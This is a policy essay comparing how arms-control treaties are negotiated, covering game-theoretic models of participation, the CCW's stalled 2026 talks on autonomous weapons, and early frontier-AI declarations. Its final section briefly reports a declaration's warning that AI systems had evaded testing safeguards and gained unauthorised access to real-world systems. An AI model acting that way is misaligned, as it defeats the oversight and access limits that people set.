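All three bans seem fast compared with the CWC, which took more than twelve years, or more than eight counting from 1984, when the working group began drafting a text. The Cold War and the subject itself caused much of that delay. The CWC contains about a hundred pages of rules on inspecting factories and storage sites, whereas the landmine treaty has no routine inspections.

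The CTBT is a fairer comparison. Its negotiators needed 32 months under the consensus rule, with all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states taking part. The Arms Trade Treaty took eight months longer, almost all of them also under a consensus rule. CCW members were faster still with their protocol on clearing explosives after a war, whose aim no major power opposed. They agreed to negotiate it in December 2002 and adopted it by consensus in November 2003, which was less time than the ban on cluster munitions took.

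Consensus is therefore slow mainly when a state that dislikes the likely result can block it. The three bans were quick because such states had stayed away or had no veto, which is also why so few major powers have joined them. The choice of starting date also makes the bans look quicker. The nuclear ban took 52 months counted from the Oslo conference of March 2013, and the Arms Trade Treaty took 76 months counted from the General Assembly's first resolution in 2006.

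How soon a treaty enters into force depends more on its final clauses than on how its negotiators vote. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and got them in a year. The nuclear ban needed 50 and took more than three years, although its negotiators had worked faster. The CWC needed 65 and entered into force 56 months after the Conference on Disarmament finished the text.

Consensus also does not guarantee that the major powers will join. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states signed the CTBT, but the U.S. Senate voted it down in 1999, China has never ratified it and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. Major powers have followed the test ban more closely than the cluster munitions ban, although the test ban has never been in force. The treaty explains only part of this restraint. The United States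 had conducted more than a thousand tests and could study its warheads by computer, and several of the moratoriums on testing began before the negotiations.

### Strict terms or wide membership

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that governments comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. Members can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs heavier punishments. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can protect a cut of 5%, but even endless retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

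Downs and colleagues also describe how Mediterranean governments, putting agreement first, reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing every meaningful limit on dumping. Pollution then increased. The 1996 protocol on landmines, which had "little or no impact" on American forces, came from a similar bargain. One remedy is to admit only states that will seldom want to cheat and let them set a higher standard. That could explain why many deep agreements have few members, but Downs and colleagues say they "do not know" whether states must choose between depth and membership.

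A strictly worded treaty can be deep in this sense for some members and shallow for others. The landmine ban has identical terms for Tonga and Finland, but Finland had to give up a million mines and Tonga almost nothing. States with nothing to give up can easily join a strict treaty, so a long list of parties is poor evidence that a treaty is deep.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) argues that the trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. In his example, five states pollute a common resource. Without a treaty, four would emit one unit each and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty that sets a different limit for each state reduces the total to 2.18. If the four leave out the fifth, the total is 3.47. Those four also emit more combined (1.47 instead of 0.84) because each gets less in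 return for its own cuts.

The result depends on the assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state has accepted it, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation. In his model, the fifth state would be better off staying out while the others cut their emissions, and only the unanimity rule prevents it from doing so. The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons allowed states to stay out, since each ban could take effect without any particular state.

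A ban is also the clearest case of one policy for everyone, because the permitted level is zero. The negotiators in Oslo and Dublin varied only how long states had to reach it. The NPT, with its separate terms for five nuclear-armed states and its 190 or so parties, is closer to the kind of agreement Gilligan recommends. But resentment of those unequal terms produced the nuclear ban. Different terms for different states can therefore widen the membership of a weapons treaty, but they have a drawback that does not appear in a model of pollution. If a treaty is meant to make a weapon illegitimate, exempting the states that own most of those weapons undermines that purpose.

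Negotiators have some room between these positions. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that a simple trade-off between depth and membership is "probably misleading", because depth has several dimensions. In their data on more than 200 environmental treaties, those with precise obligations tended to have fewer members, but those with provisions for assistance tended to have more. The landmine treaty has both features, and its promise of help with clearance gave countries such as Cambodia and Mozambique a reason to accept a strict deadline, though it offered nothing that Russia or China needed.

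### A treaty among ten states

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett asks which treaties would survive when no authority can force states to join or comply. He calls such a treaty self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving, no outsider can gain by joining, and the members would want to carry out any threat that holds it together.

Suppose that ten identical states can each show restraint, for example by giving up a weapon. A state that shows restraint loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 1.5, so none does. If all ten show restraint, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, for a total of 75.

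Members of a treaty decide jointly, so they show restraint only if they benefit as a group, which takes at least three members. With three, each member gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 3. If one member left, the other two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop. Everyone would then get zero, and the state that left would have lost 0.5. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 3 outside and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 inside. The coalition of three is therefore stable, but it produces a total gain of 22.5, compared with 75 if all ten states showed restraint.

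A treaty of all ten states would fall apart. A state that left would get 9 instead of 7.5, because the other nine would still gain 6.5 each by continuing and so could not credibly threaten to stop. The same reasoning applies at every size down to three.

In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 2.5, so the stable number is three. Large coalitions form in this model when there is little to gain from them. If restraint cost 9.5, for example, all ten states would be needed and would stay, but each would gain only 0.5, for a total of 5.

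This version fits the arms trade best. An exporter that refuses a sale loses the money, while the benefit of fewer bombs goes mostly to people elsewhere, and a competitor may make the sale anyway. Yet the Arms Trade Treaty has 118 parties, far more than a small coalition, probably because each government decides for itself what counts as an overriding risk, so joining costs much less than 2.5. Under the model, few large exporters would probably stay if another body could order a government to refuse a sale.

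Now suppose that a state's restraint is worth 3 to itself instead of 1, and still worth 1 to every other state. Each state then gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 from its own restraint whatever the others do, so all ten join without being threatened. Barrett describes ozone-depleting chemicals this way, because each industrial country stood to gain enough from a ban that it would have acted alone.

Most members of the landmine ban were in this position. A mined country got help and a deadline, and a country without hostile neighbours gave up a weapon it hardly expected to use. Governments also gained reputation at home. Petrova, in *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, connects the bans on landmines and cluster munitions with the pursuit of status by states that acted against the wishes of the major powers. A state with neither a bomb nor a nuclear-armed ally was in a similar position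 with the nuclear ban, since it gave up almost nothing by joining. A treaty can give such states a common date and standard, though restraint is worthwhile for them even without one.

In the last version, one of the ten states has a rival that stays out, and the rival's threat raises that state's cost of restraint to 6. Its own restraint now leaves it 3 worse off. It gets 3 + 8 − 6 = 5 as one of nine members and 8 if it leaves, so it leaves. The remaining eight still gain 0.5 each from their own restraint and have no reason to follow it. If the rival joined and kept its word, the threatened state's cost would return to 2.5 and it would rejoin.

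Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were in this position, with Russia as the rival. Their five exits from the landmine ban are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. No sixth state has followed, perhaps because the remaining members have little to fear from those that left. Finnish mines do not threaten Norway or Germany, so Finland's exit did not make membership riskier for them or anyone else. An exit would make membership riskier if a remaining member regarded its departing neighbour as an enemy. India and Pakistan would be such a pair, but neither has joined.

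Barrett's model assumes that all states are alike, which is its main weakness when applied to weapons. The 112 parties to the cluster munitions ban gave up perhaps an eighth of the world's stocks, so the number of states in a coalition can be a misleading measure of how much restraint it provides.

### Making it costly to stay out

In the last version of the example, a penalty of just over 3 for leaving would have kept the threatened state in. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), Barrett argues that negotiators pay too little attention to such incentives. The drafters of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, concentrated on targets and timetables and neglected enforcement and participation. He thinks the hardest problem is deterring states from staying out while still enjoying the benefits. One solution is to restrict trade with outsiders. Once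 enough states have joined, the others want to follow the majority and join too.

The CWC is the only one of the six treaties that restricts trade with non-members. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading with them in certain chemicals, many of which have civilian uses. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification because they feared losing export sales, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 to 26 in April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Trade was one of several reasons for the vote, since the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

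Shipping is another example. Downs and colleagues describe how rules against oil pollution began to work when ports could turn away or detain tankers without the right certificate, which cost an operator about $20,000 a day. The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have nothing similar. Few civilian businesses depend on trade in landmines, so a trade clause would block little commerce. Supporters of the bans have had to rely on less direct pressure.

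### How a ban might reach outsiders

Political scientist Richard Price explained one form of that pressure in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He argued that campaigners linked landmines to older objections to indiscriminate weapons and shifted the burden of proof from critics, who had been expected to show why a weapon should be banned, to governments, which now had to explain why they needed it.

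Adam Bower took the argument further in his 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a study of the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court. He concludes that both treaties have had substantial effects, although critics had called such treaties utopian and even counterproductive because the states with the most military and economic resources rejected them. In an earlier paper on landmines, *Authority in the Breach?*, he addressed how the treaty could influence states that never consented to it, which its origins made unlikely. He argues that a treaty can change the standard by which governments judge one another, including governments that have not joined. Birdsall (2018) notes in a review of the book that Bower accepts that this influence has limits.

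Price's claim about the burden of proof has held up well. When the United States sent mines and cluster munitions to Ukraine, officials explained how soon the mines would go inert and how few submunitions would fail to explode. The five governments that left the landmine ban gave detailed reasons and said they would still follow other rules of war. In the 1980s hardly any government would have felt obliged to explain such decisions. But these governments only had to explain themselves, and none changed its plans because others found its reasons unconvincing.

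Bower's broader claim is harder to defend now than in 2017, when his book appeared. Myanmar's army was then one of very few still laying mines, and American policy was close to the treaty's terms. Both have since changed. The landmine ban probably shaped what non-members regarded as normal in the 2000s and 2010s, but the evidence comes mostly from years when the major powers were not fighting wars in which they wanted mines.

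Pressure has worked better where an outsider needed something from a member. Military bases are the clearest example. After Italy, Norway and Spain joined the landmine ban, American forces removed the anti-personnel mines they had stored there. But Britain, Germany, Japan and Qatar considered American mines on their territory to be outside their jurisdiction and let them stay.

Investors have had a similar, uneven effect. Singapore Technologies Engineering, a company about half owned by a state investment firm, announced in 2015 that it no longer made landmines or cluster munitions, years after Norway's pension fund had excluded it. Singapore has not joined the treaty banning either weapon. Like Textron in the United States, the company had other products to sell and foreign shareholders to please, while a Russian or North Korean arsenal has neither.

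Members have been more hesitant to use their place in international supply chains to put pressure on outsiders. A member that makes an essential component has power over an outsider, but using it can hurt the member's allies and its own companies. When Britain suspended arms licences for Israel in 2024, it exempted F-35 parts because it did not want to disrupt the programme for everyone else.

Customary law has done the least. The Red Cross published a large study of customary humanitarian law in 2005, eight years after the landmine ban. It found that custom prohibits chemical weapons for all states, including those outside the CWC, but that for landmines it requires only particular care to limit their indiscriminate effects. At about the same time, Price described a customary rule against landmines as emerging, and it has not visibly advanced since. We would expect this difference between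 the two weapons under the persistent objector rule, because no major power claims a right to use chemical weapons.

### Do states ban only what they no longer need?

Sceptics think these channels explain very little. In their view, governments give up weapons that have lost their military value and then credit a treaty. This argument follows from the work of Downs and colleagues, since compliance will be high when a treaty requires only what states already intended to do.

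The departures of 2025 and 2026 are the sceptics' best evidence, because states left when they needed mines again. But the sceptics' argument applies equally to treaties made by consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990, more than two years before the CWC was finished, to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which their generals no longer valued much. The CWC therefore did not test whether the major powers would give up something they needed. Their membership also did not guarantee that a government at war would comply. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after that.

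Other cases are harder for sceptics to explain. Colombia joined the landmine ban in 2000, during a civil war against guerrillas who used mines heavily. It destroyed its stockpile by 2004 and then cleared the minefields its army had laid around its bases. Those mines had a military purpose, and the enemy was not bound by the treaty. Britain tried to keep the M85 submunition until two days before the end of the Dublin conference, which suggests it still considered the weapon useful.

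These cases do not rule out a weaker form of the sceptical argument. Colombia's guerrillas could raid a base but not invade the country, and Britain had no enemy at its border in 2008. Governments have given up weapons they would have preferred to keep, but there is no clear case on record, under either method of negotiation, of a treaty leading a government to give up a weapon it thought essential to its survival.

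### Does leaving a consensus forum weaken it?

States that prefer consensus also complain that each treaty made elsewhere leaves the old forums with less purpose and fewer committed participants. Egypt raised this kind of objection to the arms trade vote in 2013, and Rosert argued along similar lines for staying in the CCW.

The complaint does not explain the decline of the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference finished its last treaty text, the CTBT, in the summer of 1996, before Axworthy invited countries to sign a landmine ban. Its members have since been deadlocked mainly over material for nuclear weapons and over weapons in space, and no coalition has negotiated a treaty on either subject.

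The evidence from the CCW is mixed. The landmine ban did not stop its members from working, since they extended the whole convention to civil wars in 2001 and adopted the protocol on clearing explosives in 2003. Rival negotiations even helped to start talks by pushing a reluctant United States to make proposals. The United States resisted CCW negotiations on cluster munitions in 2006 but supported them in June 2007, four months after the Oslo Declaration. It had similarly turned to the Conference on Disarmament three months after the first Ottawa meeting. Its critics suspected that in both cases it mainly wanted to slow the stricter treaty down.

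The damage came later, in 2011, when the CCW had a draft protocol that the major powers could accept. The Dublin treaty gave the states that had already banned cluster munitions a reason to block this weaker text. CCW members have adopted no new protocol since the ban. Worsening relations between Russia and the West would have made agreement difficult in any case, but the 2011 talks collapsed before relations reached their worst, and the collapse was due more to the Dublin treaty.

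The possibility of a vote made the last weeks of the Arms Trade Treaty talks more productive, but it could make it harder to open the next negotiation by consensus. A government that wants to avoid being outvoted in the General Assembly, as Iran, North Korea and Syria were, has a reason to object earlier, when states decide whether to negotiate at all and before there is a text to vote on. Nobody has shown that governments reason like this, and some were blocking mandates long before 2013.

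## Autonomous weapons after the Geneva conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. About 100 of the 128 members wanted talks on binding rules, but Russia objected before there was a text that anyone could take to a vote elsewhere. The resulting mandate does not contain the word "negotiate".

### Twelve years of discussion

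CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014. They set up an expert group, which began work in 2017, and endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019. At their 2021 review conference they agreed only to keep talking (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021), and Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States. In 2023 they gave the expert group until the end of 2026 to write elements of a possible instrument. By November 2025, 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, had signed a joint paper (United Nations, 2025). Brazil, one of its drafters, said it supported the group's draft and a move to negotiations within the CCW.

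On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had urged governments not to let anyone weaken the draft. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that objections from the United States and Russia had put any agreement in doubt. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Løvold of Lex International, a legal group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the adopted report as heavily watered down.

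### The General Assembly's votes

The General Assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table shows the votes in its First Committee.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, the United States and three others |

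The full UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Computer Weekly lists that year's opponents. The Assembly adopted the second in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The United States voted for both but joined Russia in opposing the third, which 156 states supported in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

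These majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because a government could vote for all three resolutions from 2023 to 2025 and still oppose binding rules. None of them opened negotiations. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the second arranged consultations, and the third called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

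The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Every UN member could attend, including the 65 or so that do not belong to the CCW, and 96 states took part, along with campaign groups and the Red Cross. Delegates could raise subjects that the expert group in Geneva, which concentrates on the laws of war, had mostly left aside, such as human rights and the danger that armed groups would obtain the weapons. But the consultations had no authority to negotiate a treaty or to recommend negotiations. The 2016 working group that prepared the way for the nuclear weapons ban could recommend negotiations, and it voted to do so. The New York meeting showed that the Assembly could discuss autonomous weapons despite Russia's opposition, but it did little to bring a treaty closer.

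### Five days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observer rights when Russia objected to letting the European Union speak, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was at least two years old. Australia and 49 other states had criticised attempts to shut observers out in a paper that the United Nations (2025) published. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that members never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

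Supporters of a treaty had prepared two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted members to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, describes an Irish-led plan for three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. This was short by CCW standards, but delegates had negotiated the whole nuclear weapons ban in slightly less time. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, according to Løvold, while a clear majority backed a slower proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

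It is less clear how firm that majority was. Jurist, a legal news service, cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put the figure at around 100. But being open to negotiation is a weaker commitment than asking for it, and only 50 states had signed a call for a strict negotiating mandate in October.

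The proposal lost ground from Thursday onwards. The table follows Løvold's account of the drafts, most of which delegates discussed behind closed doors.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
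| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Other accounts support the main points. Reuters saw a draft on Friday that asked members to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", and reported that Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026)). Rauf, who does not work for the campaign, also said that the final text dropped "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, "prohibitions and restrictions".

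The supporters made their largest concession before the argument over the word "negotiate". By two o'clock on Saturday morning they had dropped the promise that the result would be legally binding, so Russia was refusing to negotiate even an instrument that might be voluntary. It also rejected wording from the CCW's own full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

Under the new mandate, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Members will therefore need consensus at least twice more, once in the group and once at the meeting that receives its work. The new mandate made some progress by covering the instrument itself rather than only "elements" of one, as the previous mandate did. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant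 step forward". A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". The Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### What Russia and the United States want

Russia's main argument is that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It has also rejected the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which most supporters of new rules wanted at their centre. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Russia considered the phrase subjective and unconnected with international law. In a 2023 UN debate, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different" (CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). On the last day of the conference, delegates heard that the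 head of the Russian delegation had no instructions allowing him to accept any negotiations.

The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants each government to apply existing law to its own forces. In the expert group it objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that humanitarian law did not require. Its part in the final night is less clear than Russia's. Løvold says that both countries weakened the text during the week, but he and Rauf attribute the last deletions to Russia. Reuters saw delegates from the two countries gathered around the chair as Friday's deadline approached. The United States may have had no need to object while Russia was doing so.

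The argument from existing law has some force. Humanitarian law forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a weapon that cannot be aimed at a military target is illegal whether a person or a program controls it. But the law also requires an attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and to call off an attack if circumstances change. If a commander releases a weapon that searches an area for two hours, a bus carrying civilians may arrive after the commander has weighed the harm. Existing law does not specify how large an area or how long a search is acceptable, or who must be able to stop the weapon. A treaty could settle those questions, but a government that wants freedom to experiment has a reason to leave them open.

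### The choices now open

Supporters of a treaty have four choices.

| Choice | Who could start it | Decision rule | Who would probably stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in the CCW until 2028 | The expert group already has its mandate | Consensus | Nobody |
| Call a vote inside the CCW | Any member, most likely one of the seven | Two-thirds, if members accept that they may vote | Russia, the United States, Israel and India would probably reject the protocol |
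| Seek a General Assembly mandate | Any UN member | Assembly rules, which permit votes, unless the mandate requires consensus | The same four, which could still attend and argue |
| Start a free-standing process | A core group with a host and money | Rules set by the host and core group, probably with a two-thirds vote as a last resort | The same four, and probably some states that fear Russia |

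A vote inside the CCW is legally possible but awkward. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Such a conference may agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", but the article doesn't define what counts as agreement. If all 128 members voted, a two-thirds majority would require 86 votes, so the 98 states in the campaign's count would be enough. Some of those 98 would probably vote no or abstain, because they want a treaty but also want to keep their veto in the CCW. Before any vote, Russia would contest the rules of procedure, as it did in November.

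The gain from winning such a vote would be modest. A CCW protocol binds only the members that accept it, so the United States and Russia could stay outside it as easily as outside a separate treaty. The supporters would keep the convention's secretariat and name, but they might lose the major military powers' cooperation on the existing protocols.

A General Assembly mandate would be easier to obtain. The talks would include the UN members outside the CCW, and Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* notes that regional meetings from Latin America to Africa have already called for regulation. Supporters could propose a resolution in the First Committee in October 2027, or earlier in the full Assembly. It would attract fewer than 163 votes, because some governments that support a yearly expression of concern would vote against negotiations or abstain, particularly if the United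 States lobbied its allies as it did in 2016. But the Assembly opened the nuclear weapons talks with 113 votes in favour, and nuclear weapons divided America's allies from other governments at least as sharply. Supporters will have to do without Secretary-General António Guterres, who set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations and leaves office at the end of that year.

The seven states behind the one-year proposal would be an experienced core group for a free-standing process. Austria, Ireland and Mexico helped lead all three talks that banned landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Austria also brought 144 states to a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, much as Norway and Mexico had gathered support for the nuclear ban. But the group would have to find money for the talks, and Norway, which paid for many delegates in the cluster munition talks, is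 not among the seven.

No government appears to have committed itself to any of the alternatives since 21 November, though some campaigners have. Løvold wrote on the day the conference ended that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them "elsewhere", but did not say which route he preferred. Rauf believes the most committed governments are increasingly prepared to leave, but expects their decision to depend on what the expert group produces by 2028.

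Governments can delay choosing between the CCW and the Assembly. They could let the expert group work in 2027 while preparing a resolution, then take a finished draft to the Assembly if one member blocked it, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. But this plan would give Russia another reason to keep the group from finishing a draft.

### Whether to stay

By 2022, Human Rights Watch had urged governments to look outside the CCW, arguing that consensus gave a few military powers control of the outcome. Stop Killer Robots criticised the November decision for delaying prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. The record since 2021 strengthens the case for working outside the CCW. After that year's conference, campaigners said a separate process might be needed, and Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister called for new international law. Their governments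 stayed in the CCW, and in 2026 Russia and the United States prevented a mandate, as they had in 2021.

The states that want to stay argue that rules on autonomous weapons will achieve little without the countries developing the weapons. Some supporters of a treaty, such as Brazil, hold this view strongly. Brazil was one of the seven states behind the one-year plan, and a year earlier it had called in a paper for negotiations "within the CCW" (United Nations, 2025). On the last day its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was still urging delegates to compromise, saying they could not leave "with empty hands". Brazil would probably belong to any core group, so its reluctance to see the conference fail makes a walkout in early 2027 improbable.

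Many governments that disagree about a treaty still accept some version of a "two-tiered approach", in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets or how long they operate. Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, examined this common ground in a 2024 study of the approach. After the conference, Thöni said that members still had to decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

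States can agree on the two-tier structure and still disagree about which weapons belong in each tier. China told the expert group in 2022 that it would prohibit only weapons with a combination of extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon. CCW states could therefore agree on a two-tier protocol whose first tier prohibited almost nothing, which would resemble the 1996 rules on landmines more than the 1997 ban.

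The best precedent for staying in the CCW is its protocol on blinding laser weapons, which members adopted by consensus in 1995, before armies had deployed the weapons widely. That protocol worked because no major power much wanted them. Russia and the United States do want autonomous weapons, so two more years of the same talks are unlikely to change their position. The time could still be useful if supporters used it to agree on a draft among themselves, because the three earlier bans all moved fastest when a small group already had one.

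### A weapon made partly of software

Autonomous weapons would be harder to regulate by treaty than mines or cluster bombs, because autonomy can be a setting rather than an object. Suppose an army has 10,000 identical attack drones with three modes. In the first, a soldier steers the drone to its target. In the second, the software proposes a target and the soldier approves it. In the third, the drone chooses and attacks a target by itself if it loses its radio link. A treaty that required human approval of each target would forbid only the third mode. An inspector could count the drones and take one apart without learning which mode the army planned to use, and a software update could add the third mode to all 10,000 overnight.

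The earlier bans also had little inspection, but researchers could check compliance in other ways. Members of the landmine and cluster munition treaties destroyed millions of weapons that somebody could count, and deminers could identify a weapon from its remnants in the ground, as they did in Lebanon. A drone's wreckage may show its maker and sensors, but it seldom shows whether a person approved the final attack. This weakens stigma as well as enforcement, because campaigners cannot easily shame a government for a violation they cannot prove. Hidden violations would also be more dangerous than they were with mines, because a fleet that could switch to autonomous attack in a day might change the balance between two armies.

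Negotiators could reduce this problem by choosing rules that depend less on the software. They could ban weapons designed to attack people, which would need suitable sensors and training data, and allow those that attack only missiles or armoured vehicles. They could also require armies to keep a record of each attack, which investigators could later request. Neither rule would catch a determined cheat, because a camera that recognises a tank can also recognise a person, and a government controls its own records. These rules would be more useful among states that broadly intended to comply and wanted to reassure one another.

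### Ukraine and the states on both sides

The war in Ukraine makes the subject more urgent and agreement less likely. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, reports that both sides have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and even attack. Jamming is a large part of the reason, since a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is much harder to stop. But according to activists in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in only a few instances and have not been widely deployed. Supporters may therefore still have time to act before armies depend on these weapons, though less than they had in 2021.

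Governments were already using mines and cluster munitions when they banned them, but many armies then thought those weapons were losing their value, whereas most now expect autonomous weapons to gain it. This expectation particularly affects the states closest to Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all abstained in the First Committee's vote of 2024. All but Ukraine have since left the landmine ban, and they would be reluctant to accept new limits that did not bind Russia. Finland, a partial exception, also left the landmine ban but signed the 2025 paper in favour of CCW negotiations. It could do so safely because Russia would have had to agree to the result.

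Some of the treaty's supporters also build the technology. France, Germany and Italy signed both the 2025 paper and the October 2026 call for a mandate, and all three have large arms industries. Helsing, a German company, supplies Ukraine with strike drones that can find a target again after losing their signal, though the company says a person stays responsible for critical decisions. If these countries joined a treaty made outside the CCW, it would affect real weapons from the start, unlike the nuclear ban.

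In return for their support, they would probably ask for terms like those agreed in the cluster munition talks, where Germany got a definition that left its own artillery shell legal and American allies got a clause protecting joint operations. Without such terms, a German battery that relied on American software to identify targets might break the treaty without knowing it. Austria and the campaigners would prefer a strict text, but it could lose France and Germany, and the remaining members would have few such weapons to give up. The negotiators in Dublin defined a narrow exemption for cluster munitions, but features of software are harder to define and easier to change after signing.

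Britain's position is less promising. It did not support the October call and has long argued that existing law is sufficient. It changed its position on cluster munitions late in the Dublin conference, but it was then taking part in talks that were close to producing a treaty.

### Voluntary declarations

A voluntary declaration on military AI would be easier to agree on than a treaty, but it would not bind any state. In 2023 the United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and more than 50 states endorsed it. A separate series of summits has produced further texts. Such declarations can give armies a common vocabulary and encourage them to test their systems. They also avoid the argument over inspection, because there is nothing to enforce.

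They used to have the advantage that major powers would sign them, but major powers now do so less reliably. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a joint text. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused, according to CIGI, a Canadian research institute. The United States and Russia had also opposed two General Assembly resolutions on military AI in late 2025. The First Committee approved the one on its general risks by 166 votes to 5 and the one on its use in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

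The UN held further talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026. Participants considered information exchanges, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that they reached no consensus on any of these measures.

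## Whether a coalition of states could make a frontier AI agreement

Governments that want rules for frontier AI have made less progress than those that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Several groups of them have published joint declarations since September 2026, but none is a treaty or opens negotiations on one. The closest parallel is the landmine talks in late 1996, when like-minded governments had agreed on an aim but had barely begun to discuss a text.

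### The call for control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the most prominent declaration on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signers warned that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three demands:

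- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

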